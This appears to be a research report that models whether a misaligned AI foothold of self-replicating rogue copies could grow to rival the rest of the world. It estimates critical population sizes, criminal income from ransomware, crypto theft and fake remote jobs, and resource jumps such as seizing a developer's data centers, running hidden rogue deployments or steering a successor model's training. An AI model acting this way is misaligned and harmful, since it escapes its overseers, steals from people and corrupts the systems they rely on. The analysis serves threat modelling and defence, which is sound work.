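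The debate has since moved to larger actors. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a period in which accelerating growth lets the leading country pull further ahead and, if it tries hard to, eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. This helps whoever leads, which is normally the aligned majority rather than the misaligned foothold.

A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small nation could do it, partly because the leaks Hanson describes might stop. If AI systems did all the sensitive research, no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. A foothold would have this advantage from the start, and it could still read whatever the majority published. But the commenter said the small nation would need a head start of months or years in AI-driven research,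 and the rest of the world would have to refrain from attacking it or cutting off its trade. A foothold could count on that restraint only until someone found it.

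## Do small actors grow faster or more slowly than large ones?

The parity formula gives each side a fixed growth rate, but an actor's rate may depend on how much it already has. A simple way to express this is to let an actor of size *N* add resources at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *c* × *N*^*k*,

where *c* reflects the actor's skill and opportunities and *k* measures returns to scale. Dividing by *N* gives the proportional growth rate, *c* × *N*^(*k* − 1). If *k* is exactly 1, size makes no difference. If *k* is 1.1, an actor a thousand times larger grows about twice as fast in proportional terms, because 1,000 to the power 0.1 is about 2. If *k* is 0.9, the small actor grows twice as fast.

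These small departures from 1 have large effects over time. Suppose the majority acts as a single actor whose chips initially grow 2.6-fold a year, and the foothold starts with a thousandth as many chips and has the same *c*. With *k* = 0.9, the foothold grows nearly sevenfold in the first year or so, and after ten years it has about a twentieth as many chips as the majority. With *k* = 1.1, the foothold initially grows only 1.6-fold a year, and after five years the majority has about 43,000 times as many chips.

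Diminishing returns alone, however, can't make a foothold overtake a single large rival; the foothold also needs a better method. With the same *c* and *k*, the small actor follows the same growth path as the large one, only later, and its growth advantage disappears as the two approach the same size.

### One large actor or many?

If the majority were a thousand separate organizations with 20,000 chips each, it would have no advantage of scale over a foothold with 20,000 chips, whatever the value of *k*. The real majority is less divided. Google has about 5 million chips, 250 times as many as the foothold, so with *k* = 1.1 it would grow about 1.7 times as fast as the foothold. Companies also buy from the same chipmakers and build on one another's software, so even a small company gets some of the benefits of a large economy.

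In 2025 work at Forethought, Tom Davidson treats trade as the deciding factor. Davidson considers a world in which AI and robots can do all work, so output can buy more labor, which produces more output, and growth speeds up over time. In Davidson's illustrative graphs, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, which corresponds to *k* = 2. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of the British one, so its growth rate would be eight times as high. The ratio between the two economies, which would stay constant if both grew exponentially at the same rate, would then increase without limit.

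But if countries trade, they grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, so the other countries could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest in this way. The United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. As a precedent, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

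A foothold that had to live on its own resources would do very badly in such a world, but a hidden one can buy electricity and chips from the same suppliers as everyone else. It then shares in the majority's returns to scale until someone discovers it and cuts it off. The majority could then act as one of Davidson's blocs. Davidson notes that real blocs might hesitate to exclude anyone, because if 51 of 100 equal members outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The majority would not have this reason to hesitate over a rogue AI, because shutting it out sets no precedent for excluding one another.

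Davidson's main reason for doubting that the leader in AI could outgrow the world is that others could copy its technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology already developed elsewhere. To prevent this, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad and keep out spies and hackers. Davidson thinks the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. A foothold would benefit from copying too, but copying does little to help an actor get ahead of the leaders once it has caught up.

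Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. The company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, then acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. This case is closer to a foothold, because the company's starting share of about a four-hundredth is not much larger than the foothold's thousandth. If the company has nine months before a rival catches up, its capital has to double every month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work, but later added that more capable AI would make the faster pace more plausible. The monopoly makes the company's growth conceivable, and a foothold facing a majority with equally good AI doesn't have one.

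### Where returns diminish and where they increase

A system that breaks into computers will probably take the worst-defended ones first. If the effort needed to take one more computer doubles each time the number already taken rises tenfold, *k* is about 0.7, and a foothold that grows from 20 computers to 20,000 ends up with about an eighth of its original growth rate. Growth slows further when defenders fix the vulnerabilities that earlier break-ins revealed. Buying hardware also gets harder with size, because a large buyer pushes up the price of chips when they are in short supply.

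Some activities need a minimum scale, which favors large actors. A foothold with 500 chips can't train a leading model if that takes 10,000 chips or more. Minimum scale matters less to a foothold that steals or downloads a model someone else has trained.

Large groups can also divide up work. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of AI agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. On pandoc, a document converter, a single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Every agent had the same instructions, but in the larger teams some took on special roles, such as merging other agents' work. Larger teams scored higher, but the gains shrank, with the first 127 additional agents adding 17 percentage points and the next 896 adding only four.

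The larger teams in that experiment also used far more computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) held the computing budget fixed and compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. Team performance ranged from 81% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that splits easily into parts, to 70% worse, on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Teams tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that efficiency does not rise steadily with the number of agents, and that a clear team structure helps limit coordination overhead.

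How much a foothold gains from teamwork therefore depends on the job. Its copies can easily split up a search of thousands of networks for a weakness, but they help less in getting through one well-defended network, because that takes a long series of steps that each depend on the one before.

### A critical size for cooperating copies

Crawley and Tanaka also derive a formula for the critical size that teamwork can create. In the cooperative version of their model, all *N* copies make one joint attempt per round, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). If it succeeds, each copy can set up κ new ones on average. As in the version without teamwork, a fraction μ of the copies disappears each round, and the population breaks even when *p*(*N*) = μ/κ.

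To work out how *p* depends on *N*, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. The copies have to find an opening, gain access, obtain a model and enough computing power, and get the new system running. Searching one step deeper solves a constant fraction of the cases that are still failing, but it also multiplies the work. If the copies divide the search without duplicating one another's efforts, the work they can do is proportional to *N*, and the chance of failure falls slowly as the group grows:

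1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β).

Here *N*₀ is the size of a reference population, *p*₀ is its chance of success, and β is the collaboration gain, which measures how quickly failure falls as the population grows. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to the break-even probability *p*\* gives the critical size:

*N*\* = *N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*\*))^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the reference population of 16 copies has a 10% chance of success and needs 20% to break even. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4% of its current value. To break even, the chance of failure has to fall from 90% to 80%, which takes almost five doublings, so the critical size is about 463 copies. A laboratory that tested 16 copies would therefore expect them to die out, even though 500 copies of the same model would grow.

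The critical size is very sensitive to the inputs, as changing one number at a time in the formula shows:

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| The 16 copies succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| The break-even probability is 25% | about 2,900 |
| The collaboration gain is 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| The collaboration gain is 0.069 | 88 |

A modest improvement in the copies' skill cuts the critical size by four-fifths. If defenders raise losses by a quarter, the break-even probability rises from 20% to 25% and the critical size becomes six times as large.

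Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The two collaboration gains in the table are the lowest and highest they obtained. Each fit uses only three team sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test doesn't involve setting up new copies. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that present systems are near the threshold. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, measure how success changes with group size, and repeat this for each new model.

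### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer in water containing silver particles than a goldfish on its own. Animals may also need company to find mates, hunt or fend off predators. An Allee effect is weak if rarity only slows a population's growth, and strong if the population shrinks once it is below some critical size.

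Gray wolves returned to Wisconsin in the 1970s, and for years their numbers barely grew and sometimes fell. In *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves*, Stenglein and Van Deelen (2016) estimated that the population crossed its threshold, the size below which it would tend to shrink, at about 20 wolves in four or five packs. By 2011 there were more than 1,500 wolves in the region. Computer simulations suggested that the early wolves had trouble finding mates because they traveled far and potential partners were scarce.

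Such clear cases are uncommon. *Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa* (Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) compared growth models on records of 1,198 natural populations, and a model with an Allee effect ranked first for only 1.1% of them. Measurement error and changes in climate may hide some cases. A later review, *Allee effects in social species*, reports little robust evidence even for the common assumption that social animals are more prone to the effect.

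The cause of the effect seems to matter more than the kind of organism. Muir, Lajeunesse and Kramer (2024), in *The magnitude of Allee effects varies across Allee mechanisms*, combined 62 experiments and found that the strength of the effect varied with the mechanism, such as a shortage of mates or pollen, much more than between broad groups of plants and animals. An AI copy needs no mate. It would face a critical size only if setting up another copy were too hard for a few copies to do reliably. (Many invading species spread without cooperating at all.)

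If a critical size exists, it helps defenders. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* points out that an Allee effect can make a pest easier to eradicate, because a population pushed below the threshold declines without further effort. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, defenders who cut a foothold from 2,500 copies to 400 could expect the rest to die out even if they never found them all. This can fail if newcomers keep arriving, as wolves from Minnesota did while the wolf population was small. A foothold could get the same kind of help if more copies of the misaligned model kept escaping.

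### How much depends on the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka examine what happens if cooperation runs into bottlenecks. If useful work grows more slowly than the population, in proportion to *N*^0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. If a communication bottleneck makes total work level off at around 1,500 copies, the critical size is about 550. In that case, though, no population of any size can grow if the collaboration gain is below 0.026. If extra copies get in one another's way, only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow.

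Zhan and colleagues' results on pandoc suggest a gradual leveling off. If we use the share of failed tests as an estimate of the chance of failure, the collaboration gain is about 0.06 between one agent and 128, and about 0.04 between 128 and 1,024. Both are above the 0.035 in the example, though rebuilding a document converter is very different from taking over computers.

A more important assumption is that the number of copies gained from a success is proportional to the number the group already has. That makes sense if the group discovers a flaw that every copy can exploit somewhere else. But suppose each success opens a single network with room for 200 new copies, however many took part, and a quarter of all copies disappear each round. A group of 16 copies with a 10% chance of success would gain 20 copies on average and lose four, so it would grow. With the same collaboration gain as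 before, the population levels off at about 130. There is no longer a critical size, and small populations grow faster than large ones.

The loss rate may also rise with population size, because larger populations leave more traces. Suppose κ = 1.25 and μ = 0.25, which gives the same break-even probability of 0.20. If the loss rate then rises by one percentage point for every thousand copies, the critical size goes up only slightly, to about 540, but growth stops at about 10,300 copies, where losses equal additions. If the loss rate rises ten times as steeply, no population can grow. Scarcity limits growth in much the same way, since κ falls as the copies run out of computers to take over. A fixed removal capacity has the opposite effect and, as in the example of 500 chips a month, creates a tipping point even without cooperation.

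The model's critical size is too low for most populations because it is based on the average outcome, while each round's result depends on one joint attempt by the copies. With κ = 1.25 and μ = 0.25, the population doubles if the attempt succeeds and shrinks by a quarter if it fails. At the break-even success probability of 0.20, a typical run of five rounds contains one success and four failures, which leaves 63% of the original population. The average holds steady because a few lucky populations become very large. A typical population would need a success probability of about 0.29 to hold its size, which in this example requires about 16,000 copies. Splitting into separate teams would make progress steadier, but each smaller team would succeed less often.

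### A shrinking minimum

As AI gets cheaper to run, a foothold needs less hardware to be useful. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest when a capability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

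At eight chips a copy, the 463 copies in Crawley and Tanaka's example would need about 3,700 chips. If the hardware needed for the same ability fell 13-fold a year, they would need about 285 chips a year later and 22 a year after that. A foothold could therefore pass a critical size without gaining any chips. The hardware needed probably falls more slowly than that, because part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips and lower profits at AI companies. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article added that open-ended work involves retries and checking, so its cost probably falls more slowly than the cost of answering test questions. Still, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

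The majority gets the same savings, so it can afford to have an AI check every new cloud account or review old software for flaws. Better security would raise the number of copies a foothold needs. The savings apply to abilities that already exist, so to train a model better than anything the majority has, a foothold would still need about as much computing power as the leading companies use.

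## Could stolen or fraudulent income pay for sustained growth?

A foothold can grow through a loop. Its copies earn or steal money, the money rents more computers, and the additional copies bring in more money. The loop's net growth rate is

*n* = *y* × *f* − *λ*,

where *y* is income per unit of capital after running costs, *f* is the fraction of that income the foothold reinvests, and *λ* is the fraction of its capital that it loses per unit of time, for instance to closed accounts and seizures. The foothold grows only if *y* × *f* is larger than *λ*.

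Under the assumed numbers here, a foothold that reinvests its income could double in size every two to four months. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and each month's rent, $1,460, is due in advance, so that rent is the capital each chip ties up. If the chip brings in $3 an hour, it earns $2,190 a month, which covers the next month's rent and leaves $730, or 50% of the capital. Suppose the foothold reinvests 60% of that $730, spends the rest on human helpers and reserves, and loses 10% of its capital each month. It then grows by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1, or 20% a month, and doubles in a little under four months. With the same losses, an AI that needed no helpers or reserves could reinvest everything, grow at 40% a month and double about every two months.

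Buying chips would be much slower. The Amazon site in New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per chip, so $2,190 a month would be a return of only 4.4%, before electricity. A foothold that lost 10% of its hardware every month would shrink. Renting makes a little money go a long way, but the owner can cut the foothold off at any time. (Whether sellers would notice such a customer is a separate matter.)

The weakest assumption is that a chip earns $3 an hour. If anyone could earn that much with a chip that rents for $2, other customers would do the same until rents rose or earnings fell. The obvious way for an AI to earn more than other customers is to commit crimes.

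### How much money is there to take?

The largest published totals are a poor measure of criminal income. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) estimates that illicit cryptocurrency addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* estimates $158 billion. Sanctioned entities received at least $104 billion of the Chainalysis total, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Sanctions Evasion by States Drove Crypto Crime with Nearly 700% YoY Jump* (2026). Much of that was trade by states evading sanctions, which brings in no stolen money.

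Both firms identify addresses that belong to illicit actors and add up what those addresses receive, so their totals rise as they identify more addresses. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the previous year's estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Transparency International U.S. (2026) calls such private estimates "directional rather than definitive".

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported in about a million complaints, 26% more than in 2024 and five times as much as in 2020. Investment fraud accounts for $8.6 billion, fraudulent business emails for $3.0 billion and fake technical support for $2.1 billion. The total leaves out victims who didn't complain, and over 90% of it comes from the United States, so the worldwide figure must be considerably higher.

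Ransomware locks a victim's files, or threatens to publish them, until the victim pays. The FBI's figure for it is only $32 million, which the FBI itself calls artificially low because some victims report an attack without giving an amount. Two other counts are more useful:

- FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) uses suspicious-activity reports that financial firms must send to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. They show $1.1 billion in payments in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. The reports include some attempted payments and miss any that no firm noticed.
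- Chainalysis follows payments into the gangs' wallets, which it learns about from ransom notes, dark-web posts and firms that help victims, according to the security training company SANS. It tracked $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, and expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million, as The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports.

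North Korea is the most successful thief of cryptocurrency. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to its hackers, with $7.4 billion of the total taken in 2026. Public ledgers record the amounts, but investigators have to infer who the thieves were. The income is very uneven. All but about $1 billion of the 2026 figure comes from a single theft from the exchange Binance, described in Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026).

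### What criminals do with the money

Criminal gangs do invest in making more money. Chats leaked from the ransomware gang Conti in 2022 show that it had salaried programmers and testers and paid for work on new tools. The gang CL0P has built its business on buying exploits, which are ways to use a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes CL0P's first such campaign, in 2021. The exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware, which helps victims of extortion, estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

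That is roughly a hundredfold return. If CL0P had been able to reinvest everything at that rate, $300,000 would have become $30 trillion after four campaigns. CL0P ran its fifth campaign in late 2025, and all ransomware gangs together took in less than $1 billion that year. CL0P was probably short of suitable flaws and victims willing to pay, and more money would not have gotten it many more of either. A very high return on a small investment is therefore weak evidence of how fast a large foothold could grow.

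Criminals can also buy access to a company's network from brokers who have already broken in. The Record reports that Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs earned. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and the crime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ attributes this to an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. Low prices help a newcomer get started, but they also suggest that a gang with ten times the money couldn't earn ten times as much just by buying more access.

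The payments to brokers and Conti's payroll are documented. Earlier profits very likely paid for them, but that is an inference, and neither expense shows what fraction of its profits a gang reinvests. North Korea clearly spends much of its stolen money instead of reinvesting it. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, American and UN officials now openly describe stolen cryptocurrency as a key source of funds for its weapons programs.

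Criminals are a poor guide to how much an AI would reinvest, because people steal to live well or to pay for a state's weapons, and a misaligned AI might have no reason to do either. Past crime is more informative about *y*, since an AI would face the same problems of finding victims, moving money and avoiding the police.

### Fees, freezes and refusals

In the example, two-thirds of the foothold's takings go to rent, so even a small deduction from the takings slows its growth sharply. Suppose money launderers kept 20%. Each month's takings from a chip would fall from $2,190 to $1,752, leaving $292 after rent, and the net growth rate would drop from 20% a month to 2%. If fees and seizures together took more than 22%, the foothold would stop growing. Even an AI that reinvested everything could lose only about 27% of its takings before it stopped growing.

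Launderers are not scarce. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), which reports Chainalysis's figures. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. A foothold could probably pay such a network to launder its income.

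Seizing stolen money depends heavily on speed. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop 3,900 transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money. That $679 million equals about 3% of the losses victims reported that year. TRM Labs reports that after the Binance theft, cryptocurrency issuers and one network's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion, or 42% of what was taken. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. Losing 3% would barely slow the foothold in the example, but losing 42% would leave it unable to pay its rent.

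Victims can also refuse to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that, by Chainalysis's measure, the share who paid a ransom fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025. The security company Sophos found much less change, with 48% of victims paying in its 2026 survey against a four-year average of about half. Its figure covers only organizations whose data the attackers had encrypted, which have more reason to pay. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites lower payment rates than Sophos's. Verizon found that 69% of victims refused, and fewer than 21% paid in cases that the security firm GuidePoint negotiated in the third quarter of 2026.

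Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but Chainalysis's first estimate of their annual income rose only from $813 million to $820 million. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by about a third.

A newcomer would also have to compete with established gangs. FinCEN counted 267 kinds of ransomware between 2022 and 2024. The most lucrative, ALPHV/BlackCat, took about $395 million over those three years, a little under a fifth of all reported payments. Success at that scale attracted the police. American authorities disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, and American and British authorities disrupted its rival LockBit two months later. Reported payments fell by a third in 2024.

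### How long until growth meets the ceiling?

Suppose the foothold in the example starts with 100 rented chips, which bring in $2.6 million a year. The table shows how long the foothold would take to match the incomes of various criminals if nothing slowed it down, and the maximum number of chips each income could pay for at $2 per chip per hour.

| Yearly income | Amount | Chips it could rent | Months at 20% growth | Months at 40% growth |
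|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHV/BlackCat, average for 2022–2024 | $132 million | 7,500 | 21 | 12 |
| All ransomware, 2025 | $820 million | 47,000 | 31 | 17 |
| North Korean cryptocurrency theft, 2026 | $7.4 billion | 420,000 | 44 | 24 |
| All losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 1.2 million | 49 | 27 |

The foothold's income would match that of the whole ransomware business in 18 to 30 months. The losses reported to the FBI are 25 times as large, but at 20% growth a month the foothold would match them just a year and a half later. But growth would slow much earlier, because the foothold would have to take victims from every other criminal to reach these totals.

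The most a foothold could steal is small compared with legitimate spending on AI. All the ransoms of 2025 would cover about 0.08% of the nearly $1 trillion the world spends each year on AI chips and data centers, and all the losses reported to the FBI would cover about 2%. Over time, a side's share of the world's chips approaches its share of spending on new ones. If a foothold started with a thousandth of the chips and collected every ransom in the world, its share would still fall slightly. The gap is also widening. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 38% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the stock of AI chips more than doubled each year.

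AI could increase the income available from fraud by making fraud cheaper to run. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI reports that the gangs behind them use victims of human trafficking to run the conversations. An AI could do that work for very little money. Scammers also don't seem to be running out of people to deceive, since 78% of those the FBI warned in 2025 hadn't realized they were being scammed. But other criminals can use AI too, and complaints involving AI already account for $893 million in losses. Even if the FBI's total rose tenfold and a single foothold took all of it, that would equal only about a fifth of today's spending on AI hardware.

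Crime alone is thus very unlikely to pay for parity with the majority, but it could still pay for a dangerous foothold. ALPHV's average income would be enough to rent more than 5,000 chips, the tipping point in the earlier example where defenders had a fixed removal capacity.

A foothold could also steal computing power directly. Thieves used a stolen key belonging to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to consume about $600,000 of AI credits, according to the security vendor GajShield. The same sum would rent 34 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. Stolen credits need no laundering, but they last only until the owner cancels the key. They also buy only the use of someone else's model, not servers where a foothold could run its own.

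### Lawful work through fronts

Lawful income has no comparable ceiling, because customers could come from anywhere in the economy. The nearest precedent is again a North Korean scheme. The FBI describes how the government reportedly sent out thousands of people to get remote IT jobs with American and other companies under false pretenses. Their pay helps fund its weapons program, and the FBI identified dozens of companies that had hired them. The workers deceived employers about who was doing the work. An AI could do the same, or sell services through a front company.

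The return depends on how much work each copy can do. If a copy needs eight chips, renting them costs about $11,700 a month. A copy with one remote job at $8,000 a month would lose money, while a copy with three would make about $12,300 after rent, more than doubling its capital in a month. But an employer who can rent an equally good AI has little reason to keep paying $8,000 for the job. As more employers rent AIs instead, the pay for such work falls toward the cost of the chips.

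The revenue of a leading AI company gives a rough idea of what chips earn lawfully. Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of 2025 works out to 86 cents an hour for each chip it used. If its number of chips has since grown as fast as its spending on computing power, the figure rose to roughly $2.40 by the end of September 2026. That is more than the $2 rent in the example but less than the $3 income, even though Anthropic has some of the best models in the world. The chips that serve customers earn more than this average, because Anthropic also uses many chips for research that brings in no immediate revenue.

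The *Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional forecast of AI systems that copy themselves across the internet. In it, 70% of the rogue systems focus on making money, legally and illegally, and they spend most of their income on more computing power. The number of rogue systems grows exponentially at first but eventually approaches "saturation" as bottlenecks make further growth difficult. This growth curve fits the record of real crime, in which early returns can be enormous but the total stays small, though the forecast is not evidence that such systems could support themselves.

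Lawful income could keep a foothold growing beyond what crime can fund, but honest companies can earn it too, and they don't lose computers to defenders.

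## Can one action replace years of growth?

This report has so far assumed gradual growth, but a foothold could also multiply its resources in a single action, such as taking over a company's computers. A thousandfold gain equals about ten doublings, so an action with that result would replace 30 months of growth at one doubling every three months.

Such a resource jump also lets a foothold skip the sizes at which defenders would win. In the earlier example, the defenders can shut down 500 chips a month, so they would wipe out a 500-chip foothold in about a month. If the foothold seized 10,000 chips first, it would jump from 500 chips to well past the tipping point of 5,000, so its earlier growth would have given no warning.

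### The risk of trying

Whether a foothold is likely to manage a jump depends on how often it tries, how often it succeeds and what happens when it fails. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure exposes the foothold with probability *e*, after which defenders shut it down. The chance that it succeeds before a failure exposes it is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*).

If 1% of attempts succeed and 5% of failures lead to exposure, the foothold has about a 17% chance of succeeding before it is exposed. At one attempt a month, it has a 9% chance of succeeding within a year and a 43% chance of being exposed. More frequent attempts bring the outcome sooner but don't change the 17%.

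The chance of exposure matters as much as the chance of success. If 1% of failures expose the foothold, its chance of eventually succeeding rises to 50%, and at 0.1% it rises to 91%. A foothold could lower its chance of exposure by making each attempt from a separate account that can't be traced back to it. Defenders can raise that chance by investigating small failures, such as a blocked login that a busy security team would normally ignore.

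North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show how uneven the rewards are. Five of the 100 thefts that TRM Labs attributes to its hackers since 2017 brought in $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total, and one of the five brought in half of the total. The other 95 averaged about $39 million. This record can't be used to estimate *p* because it omits failed attempts. Exposure also does little harm to North Korea, since investigators can name its hackers but the police can't reach them, whereas a foothold on rented servers has no country to protect it.

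### How much did the attackers keep?

In February 2025 a hacker took control of one offline wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and emptied it. Fortune (2025) reported losses of $1.4 billion. Bybit's chief executive said the exchange would remain solvent even if it recovered nothing. Two months later, according to his figures in ForkLog, defenders had frozen only 3.8% of the money, investigators could still trace 68.6%, and 27.6% had "gone dark". Before laundering fees, the untraceable part was worth about $386 million, enough to rent 22,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each.

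The theft from Binance on October 29, 2026 was more than four times as large. It may have begun with one engineer's laptop, according to Martin's *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (2026). Binance's first investigation suggested that the laptop gave the attacker a way to submit unauthorized withdrawals, and it found no sign that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes.

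Defenders reacted quickly too. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports figures from Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Tether and Circle are companies that issue stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency, and they can block any holder's balance. Tether froze stolen assets on one network 37 minutes after they arrived, and Circle blocked $823 million before the thieves could convert it. By November 20 defenders had frozen or seized $2.85 billion, or 44% of the total by Elliptic's count. Another $2.35 billion was still at addresses linked to the theft, mainly in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

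In principle, $2.35 billion would rent 134,000 chips for a year, but the thieves were having trouble using the money. They had spread it over more than 27,000 wallets, and Elliptic saw few signs that they had turned it into cash. Between November 17 and 20 they moved ether worth $860 million but converted only about $70 million of it into bitcoin, on top of some earlier conversions. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) notes that issuers can no longer freeze stolen tokens once they are converted to bitcoin.

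A freeze stops the thieves from spending the money but doesn't return it to its owner. *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes a court action to forfeit $1.1 billion of the Binance money, a step that comes after the freeze. Binance survived the loss by replacing the missing assets from its own funds and emergency reserves within about two weeks, and by November 27 it had lifted its freeze on withdrawals (Cabral, 2026, *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*).

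Attackers can multiply their access as well as their money. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the company SolarWinds. The US government later identified them as Russian foreign intelligence. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, so a single break-in gave the hackers a possible way into thousands of organizations. The White House said in February 2021 that they had gone on to breach nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which is less than 1% of the customers affected. Using more of these openings would have taken more staff and probably brought discovery sooner. (An AI with thousands of copies would be less short of staff.)

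The hackers went unnoticed for about nine months, until the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools. Within days, FireEye, Microsoft and the web company GoDaddy took over the internet address that the malicious code contacted and used it to disable many of the installations. This didn't close the extra back doors the hackers had set up in the networks they cared about most, and it couldn't recover the emails and documents they had already copied.

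Defenders who recover only part of a haul can still leave the foothold well ahead of where it started. If a foothold doubles every three months, losing 44% of a haul sets it back by less than one doubling, or about two and a half months. If defenders recovered 99% of a thousandfold gain, the foothold would still have ten times what it started with. But the whole Binance haul equals about 0.6% of what the world spends on AI chips and data centers in a year, so a theft of that size would leave a foothold very far from parity.

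### A developer's own computers

A misaligned AI could gain a much larger share by taking control of the company that made it. If it started with one server of eight chips and seized a data center the size of the one in New Carlisle, which has 700,000 chips, its chip count would grow by more than sixteen doublings at once. Growing that much by doubling every three months would take about four years.

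A foothold that controlled all the chips Anthropic rented at the end of 2025 would have had 6% of the world's stock. To match the majority, it would have had to double four times relative to it, compared with ten times for a foothold that started with one thousandth of the stock. If the foothold doubled every three months and the majority doubled every year, it would catch up in about 16 months rather than 40.

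That calculation assumes that the foothold keeps the chips. It could hardly do so if it seized them openly, because the data centers have known addresses and their owners can cut the power. A less visible possibility is a rogue deployment on a small part of the developer's hardware, meaning a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. One percent of Anthropic's 1.2 million chips would be 12,000, more than twice the tipping point in the earlier example. But a developer short of computing power has good reason to look for 12,000 chips that do no useful work.

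The models may be more useful to the foothold than the chips. A copied model needs only a few chips to run and might be much more capable than what the foothold had before. If a misaligned system could also influence its successor's training so that the successor shared its goals, every customer who used the new model would be running a system that might work for the foothold. Customers would still own their computers and could change models once they found out, but until then a large part of the majority's AI might not be loyal to it.

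A developer's AI also starts from a better position than an outside thief. If the developer already uses it to write code and run experiments, it has some legitimate access to the systems it would need to take over. The developer can limit that access and keep logs that the AI can't alter, which lowers *p* and raises *e*.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an actor doesn't need to hold more power than everyone else combined before it can take over. His examples are Hernán Cortés, who brought down the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521; Francisco Pizarro, who entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers; and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three led small forces far from home against much larger populations. Kokotajlo attributes their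 success mainly to better technology and strategy, and thinks an AI could have similar advantages over people.

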